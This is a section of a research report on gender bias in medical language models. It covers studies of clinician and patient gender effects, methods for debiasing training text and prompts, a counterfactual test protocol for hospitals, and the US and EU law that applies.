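A teacher might ask a model to write a case in which a patient arrives with chest pain, a nurse notices a change and a doctor makes the diagnosis. The model may then have to choose each person's gender. The stories that Menz and colleagues collected suggest that the nurse would nearly always be a woman, while the doctor's gender would depend on the model and on words such as "senior". Students could repeatedly read about women who comfort patients and men who make decisions.

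Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, tested a similar choice for patients. They wrote 50 cases that did not mention the patient's sex and told four models to answer "male" or "female". GPT-4o-mini chose "female" 70% of the time, DeepSeek 61%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 59% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 36%. All four always chose "male" in cardiology and "female" in psychiatry. But the 50 cases covered 44 specialties, so most results for individual specialties come from one or two cases, each repeated ten times.

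The result depended heavily on forcing the models to choose. When they could decline to answer, GPT-4o-mini always declined, and the others declined in 58% to 84% of cases. A request for a complete teaching case often gives the model no such option, because a story usually needs pronouns.

Nobody appears to have counted how often male and female clinicians diagnose or comfort patients in teaching cases written by language models, or tested whether such cases change students' later decisions. Any effect on patients would be indirect, through what students learn.

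### Effects of the patient's gender

Research on the patient's gender is much more extensive than research on the clinician's. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) alone collected 374,275 evaluations of emergency cases from five models. Some effects are also far larger than any found for clinicians. Wong gave three models the same description of a persistent headache, blurred vision and morning nausea, changing only the patient's age and gender. The table shows how often each model recommended the emergency room.

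| Model | Man, 25 | Woman, 25 | Man, 65 | Woman, 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.7% | 6.7% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66.7% | 6.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23.3% | 0% | 90% | 90% |

Wong attributes the gap to idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a rise in pressure around the brain with no known cause, which is five to nine times as common in women, mostly those of childbearing age. The models diagnosed it more often in young women and recommended an ordinary appointment for them, although the condition can cause permanent loss of sight. They raised the possibility of a tumor more often in men. The study used one set of symptoms and ran each combination of model, age and gender 30 times.

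Other results differ by model and task. Rickman made male and female versions of the long-term care records of 617 older people and had models summarize them. Gemma's summaries of men's records included more about physical and mental health and described needs more directly than its summaries of women's records, while Llama 3's summaries showed no significant gender differences. In *The Biased Oracle*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 write what a physician would say when giving a patient a diagnosis. Responses to women scored up to 0.10 points higher for emotional empathy on a three-point scale, but the difference was not significant.

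None of these gaps can come from models associating a clinician's gender with care or diagnosis. Wong's prompts contained only the patient's words, Rickman changed the gender of the person receiving care, and Yao and colleagues gave the physician no gender. The stereotype in Rickman's and Wong's studies is that women's health needs are less serious. A model could have learned that without learning that women doctors are more caring or less expert.

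The patient's gender can also be useful medical information, because some diseases are more common in women or men. A model may apply that information badly, as in Wong's study, but ignoring it could cause errors. A doctor's gender is not comparable evidence about the patient's illness, so if changing the doctor's name from Anna to Thomas changed the diagnosis, that would be much harder to defend.

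Researchers could measure the effects of the patient's gender and the doctor's gender in one experiment by adding a referring doctor's note to Wong's case and varying the two independently. If Claude still sent about 7% of young women to the emergency room whether a man or a woman signed the note, the doctor's gender would not have affected that decision.

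## Reducing the associations and testing for them

A developer can change the text a model learns from. A hospital that buys a finished model can change the model's instructions, review its output or limit the information it receives about clinicians. Researchers have tested some of these remedies, but mostly on pronouns or word associations rather than on letters or clinical advice.

### Changing the training text

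*Gender-Neutral Large Language Models for Medical Applications* describes a way to stop old medical writing from teaching a model that surgeons are men. The researchers applied it to 379,000 abstracts (summaries of medical papers) from 1965 to 1980, in four steps:

1. A program finds every gendered pronoun, such as "him", "her" or "himself".
2. A language model, Llama 3.1 405B, identifies the person or thing that each pronoun refers to.
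3. Llama assigns that person or thing to one of six categories: patient or trial participant, occupation, named person, author of the abstract, animal, or other.
4. A program replaces the pronoun with a form of "they" if the category is "occupation", and leaves all other pronouns alone.

In one 1968 abstract, which mentions a surgeon unwilling to spend "most of his time" on abortions, the program changed "his" to "their". It leaves patients' pronouns unchanged because a patient's sex can matter medically. If a person fits two categories, such as a nurse who takes part in a trial, the program classifies them as a "patient or trial participant". When checked against human labels, Llama correctly identified what the pronoun referred to about 99% of the time and recognized 97% of the occupations.

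The program changed only 1,400 abstracts, or about one in 270. The researchers then trained one copy of the small language model BERT on the original abstracts and another, called MOBERT, on the edited set. They tested both on 50 later sentences, ten each for "physician", "surgeon", "doctor", "practitioner" and "nurse". Each sentence was missing a pronoun, and the model had to choose a form of "he", "she" or "they".

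MOBERT chose the neutral pronoun in 70% of the sentences, compared with 4% for the copy trained on the original abstracts and 40% for BERT without this medical training. Training on the original abstracts had therefore made the model's pronouns more gendered, and the edits more than reversed that effect. A small number of edits could have a large effect because few abstracts use a pronoun for an occupation, so the 1,400 edited abstracts probably included most of those that did.

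MOBERT always chose the neutral pronoun for physicians and surgeons, but did so in only three of the ten sentences about nurses. The researchers suggest that this is because MOBERT had seen too few edited examples of "nurse". But "practitioner" was about as rare in the edited abstracts, and MOBERT still chose the neutral pronoun for it in six of ten sentences. A stronger existing link between "nurse" and "she" could explain the difference, as could chance.

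The test covered only pronouns, so none of this shows that MOBERT associates women less with care or men less with authority. A model could use "their" for every nurse and still assign a higher probability to "compassionate" after "Anna" than after "Thomas". The edits also don't change descriptions of named people. In one sample of 500 pronouns that the researchers labeled by hand, 115 referred to named people and only 24 to an occupation. A more relevant test would give both models sentences such as "Dr. Anna Keller is a ___ physician", replace "Anna" with "Thomas", and compare the probabilities of "compassionate" and "leading".

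Agmon, Singer and Radinsky (2024), in *Leveraging Temporal Trends for Training Contextual Word Embeddings to Address Bias*, changed the training process instead of the text. They were concerned that older clinical trials had included too few women. While their model, TeDi-BERT, learned from trial abstracts, a second program used the model's internal representations to predict whether an abstract dated from 2010–2013 or 2016–2018. Training rewarded TeDi-BERT for making the two periods hard to distinguish, so that it would represent older findings more like newer ones.

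Agmon and colleagues tested TeDi-BERT on predictions about patients. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the score for predicting unplanned returns to intensive care rose from 0.62 to 0.64 for women and from 0.64 to 0.66 for men, so the gap between them stayed the same. The experiment did not examine how the model represents clinicians, so it is even weaker evidence on this subject than MOBERT's pronouns.

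### Fairness instructions and a second model

Most hospitals cannot retrain a model, but they can add an instruction to be fair. Jia and colleagues tested one on their forced-choice association tests. It began by telling the model it was a fair and impartial assistant. GPT-4o's mean score fell by 0.262 (p = 0.026), and DeepSeek-V3's fell by 0.237, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). The two reductions did not differ significantly, so the results don't show that the instruction works better on GPT-4o. If GPT-4o started near its average of 0.45 in the main experiment, the instruction removed a little over half of the measured association.

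Jia and colleagues also had GPT-4o review and correct DeepSeek-V3's answers, which lowered the mean score across all 24 datasets by 0.474 (p = 0.0005). DeepSeek-Chat, which appears to be the same model, had averaged 0.47 in the main experiment, so the corrected mean was probably close to zero. Associations could still remain in individual datasets, because a stereotype in one can cancel out its reverse in another when the scores are averaged. Jia and colleagues report that the review reduced bias in 75% of "categories", which probably means 18 of the 24 datasets.

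These figures combine gender with race, religion, social class and other subjects, so the gender associations could have fallen by much more or much less than the average. Jia and colleagues also measured both remedies on word associations, so the results don't show whether either makes decisions fairer. The exact procedure is uncertain because the methods section describes a different instruction ("Please make an unbiased decision") and a model that reviews its own decisions.

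A word list is also much easier to correct than a letter. A reviewing model can detect that "timid" and "weak" are both next to Anna's name and move one of them. But a letter that calls Dr. Anna Keller compassionate may be accurate, and that letter alone doesn't show whether the first model would have written the same about Thomas. The hospital could generate the letter under both names and have the reviewing model compare the two versions, or have it mark every statement that the supplied facts don't support. The second method suits the problem that Wan and colleagues found, where some of the gender gap came from details that ChatGPT had invented.

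Many models already choose women more often than equally qualified men, and an instruction to avoid bias might increase that preference. A hospital should therefore check whether the model favors either gender, both before and after adding the instruction.

### Withholding the clinician's name and gender

If a model never receives a clinician's gender, it cannot treat that clinician differently because of it. Software could replace "Dr. Anna Keller, cardiologist" with "Cardiologist 1" before the text reaches the model, and restore the name in the output. The label should keep the job and rank, since a specialist's opinion can be better evidence than a student's. It should also stay the same throughout the record, so the model can distinguish two doctors who agree from one doctor who wrote two notes.

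The software also has to remove the other clues to gender, including pronouns and greetings such as "Hi Anna", before the model writes anything. Leininger and colleagues deleted the names from résumés that models had written, but the wording still revealed gender because the models had seen the names while writing.

Even then, the model may assign a gender. The models that Menz and colleagues tested made nearly every nurse a woman without being told to, so the instructions should require the label or "they" instead of "he" or "she".

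Withholding gender works well for drafted replies and second opinions, where the clinician's gender has no bearing on the right answer. In other cases it removes something that the model or the hospital needs:

- **A patient's request.** A patient may ask for a woman to carry out an intimate examination. Ordinary software can first select the nurses who meet the request and then pass their profiles to the model without gender.
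- **A clinician who is also the patient.** If Dr. Keller is the one with chest pain, her sex is medical information. Agmon and colleagues reject methods that strip gender from clinical predictions for this reason.
- **Text about gender itself.** *Gender-Neutral Large Language Models for Medical Applications* gives the example of an abstract with a sentence on gender in surgery, which mentions "a female surgeon and her partner". Changing "her" to "their" could obscure the sentence's focus on the difficulties that women surgeons face.
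- **Checks for discrimination.** A hospital that deletes gender everywhere cannot find out whether its software disadvantages women or men. It should keep that information in a separate file that the model cannot read.

### A test that a hospital could run

A hospital can test a tool on its own tasks without access to the model's training data. The test should use the complete product, including the vendor's instructions, because the same model may behave differently in another product. Four tasks would cover most of the ways in which a clinician's gender can matter:

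| Task | Counterfactual pair | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a reply to a patient | The same message, addressed to Dr. Anna Keller or Dr. Thomas Keller | Medical advice, urgency and warmth |
| Giving a diagnosis after a colleague's note | The same case and note, signed by a woman or a man | The diagnosis, and how often the model adopts the colleague's opinion |
| Writing a recommendation letter | The same facts about a woman or a man | Word counts and unsupported claims |
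| Assigning a nurse | The same two profiles, with the genders swapped | Who gets the assignment, and how often the model reports a tie |

Test cases should come from real records after staff have removed anything that identifies a patient. Jia and colleagues ran a supplementary check with such records, altering demographic labels in case reports from MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified hospital records. They report that GPT-4o showed bias in 90% of its recommendations, although the check apparently concerned patients rather than clinicians.

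The hospital should use many names, since a single pair can give a misleading result. It should also swap one woman's name for another's. If changing "Anna" to "Laura" alters the advice as often as changing "Anna" to "Thomas", the tool is unstable, but gender is probably not the cause.

When a test asks the model to choose between two nurses, each nurse should appear first in half of the prompts, because many models choose one position in a list more often than the other. Each case needs four prompts because there are two ways to assign the genders and two possible orders. The prompt should allow the model to answer that the nurses are equally suitable, and its sample answer should not name either nurse.

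Testers should run each prompt several times, in a new session each time, so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. The repeats show how much the answers vary by chance, but they don't add new cases, so ten runs of one case should count as one observation in the final comparison.

The hospital should finalize its word lists, including a second list for each idea, before anyone reads the output. It also needs to decide in advance how large a difference would matter. A slightly warmer greeting might be acceptable, but a different dose would not.

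Clinicians should assess the drafts with names and pronouns hidden, so that they don't know which version they are reading. They should judge whether the advice is correct as well as whether it differs, since a tool can give the same wrong advice in both versions.

Suppose the hospital tests 200 cases with a colleague's note, and the recommended urgency differs between the two versions in 20 of them. The man's note leads to the more urgent advice in 15 of those cases, and the woman's in the other five. A sign test calculates how often a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven, which here is p = 0.04. A split of 13 to 7 would give p = 0.26, which is weak evidence of a preference for either gender.

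The 20 changes would deserve attention even if they split evenly, because a signature should not alter a patient's urgency. The hospital would need to compare them with the number of changes that occur when the same prompt is repeated. Finding no changes in 300 cases would not prove that the tool is safe, because the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, using a 95% confidence limit.

If the tool fails the test, the hospital can add a fairness instruction or withhold names, then repeat the test on new cases. It should also check that the fix has not made the advice less accurate, and rerun the test whenever the vendor changes the model.

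### What the law requires

American and European laws treat clinical advice and the management of staff separately:

| Law | Systems covered | Whom it mainly protects | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Affordable Care Act, Section 1557 | Tools that support clinical decisions | Patients | In force |
| US Civil Rights Act, Title VII | Any tool an employer uses in employment decisions | Staff and applicants | In force, with reduced federal enforcement |
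| EU AI Act, Annex III | Many systems for hiring and managing workers | Staff and applicants | Duties start December 2, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Annex I | Most AI medical devices | Patients | Duties start August 2, 2028 |

In the United States, section 92.210 of eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) prohibits hospitals and other organizations that receive federal health funding from discriminating by sex through the use of "patient care decision support tools". Since May 2025, they must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure sex and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. Regulators have not specified how often a hospital must assess its tools, according to McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*.

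A federal court struck down parts of the rule in October 2025, but only to the extent that they extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity. Section 92.210 is not among the affected provisions listed in the Federal Register (2026), and the rest of the rule remains in force, according to the notice. The US health department, HHS, announced in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the remaining protections against sex discrimination.

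The rule gives clinicians little protection. It does not apply to employers' employment practices and, according to National Law Review, does not cover staffing tools unrelated to clinical decisions. Another provision, section 92.206, prohibits a hospital from limiting a health professional's work because of sex, but only if the limit excludes patients or discriminates against them.

It is also unclear whether the rule covers a tool that gives less weight to a woman doctor's opinion. Her patient might get worse care because of the doctor's sex rather than the patient's own. Section 92.209 prohibits discrimination based on the sex of someone with whom a patient has "a relationship or association", which could conceivably include a doctor, but the text does not address that situation. It also does not specify whether a first name in a signed note counts as an input that measures sex.

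Staff have to rely mainly on Title VII, which prohibits sex discrimination in employment. The clearest violation is choosing a man over an equally qualified woman because of gender. Title VII can also cover disparate impact, where a rule that ignores gender puts one gender at a disadvantage without adequate justification. A promotion system that gave little credit for work done mostly by women might be an example. In September 2025, however, the federal agency that handles these complaints told its investigators to close all pending disparate-impact cases, according to the law firm Dorsey (2025). The directive did not change the statute.

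The European Union's AI Act requires developers of systems it classes as high-risk to examine training data for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination and to design the systems so that people can oversee them. An amendment, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed these duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

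Not every hospital tool will be high-risk. Medical software qualifies if it needs an outside assessment under the rules for medical devices. In *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, Taylor Wessing expects this to include most clinical decision-support software. A program that only drafts recommendation letters is unlikely to be a medical device. Lewis Silkin points out in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) that some employment software will also fall outside the high-risk class. The Act covers systems that allocate tasks according to workers' behavior or personal traits, so a program that assigned nurses only by distance and availability might not qualify.

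The delay does not suspend existing European law on equal treatment at work, which protects nurses and doctors from sex discrimination by their employers. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment also extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which could help a hospital that needs real staff records to check how a tool treats women and men.
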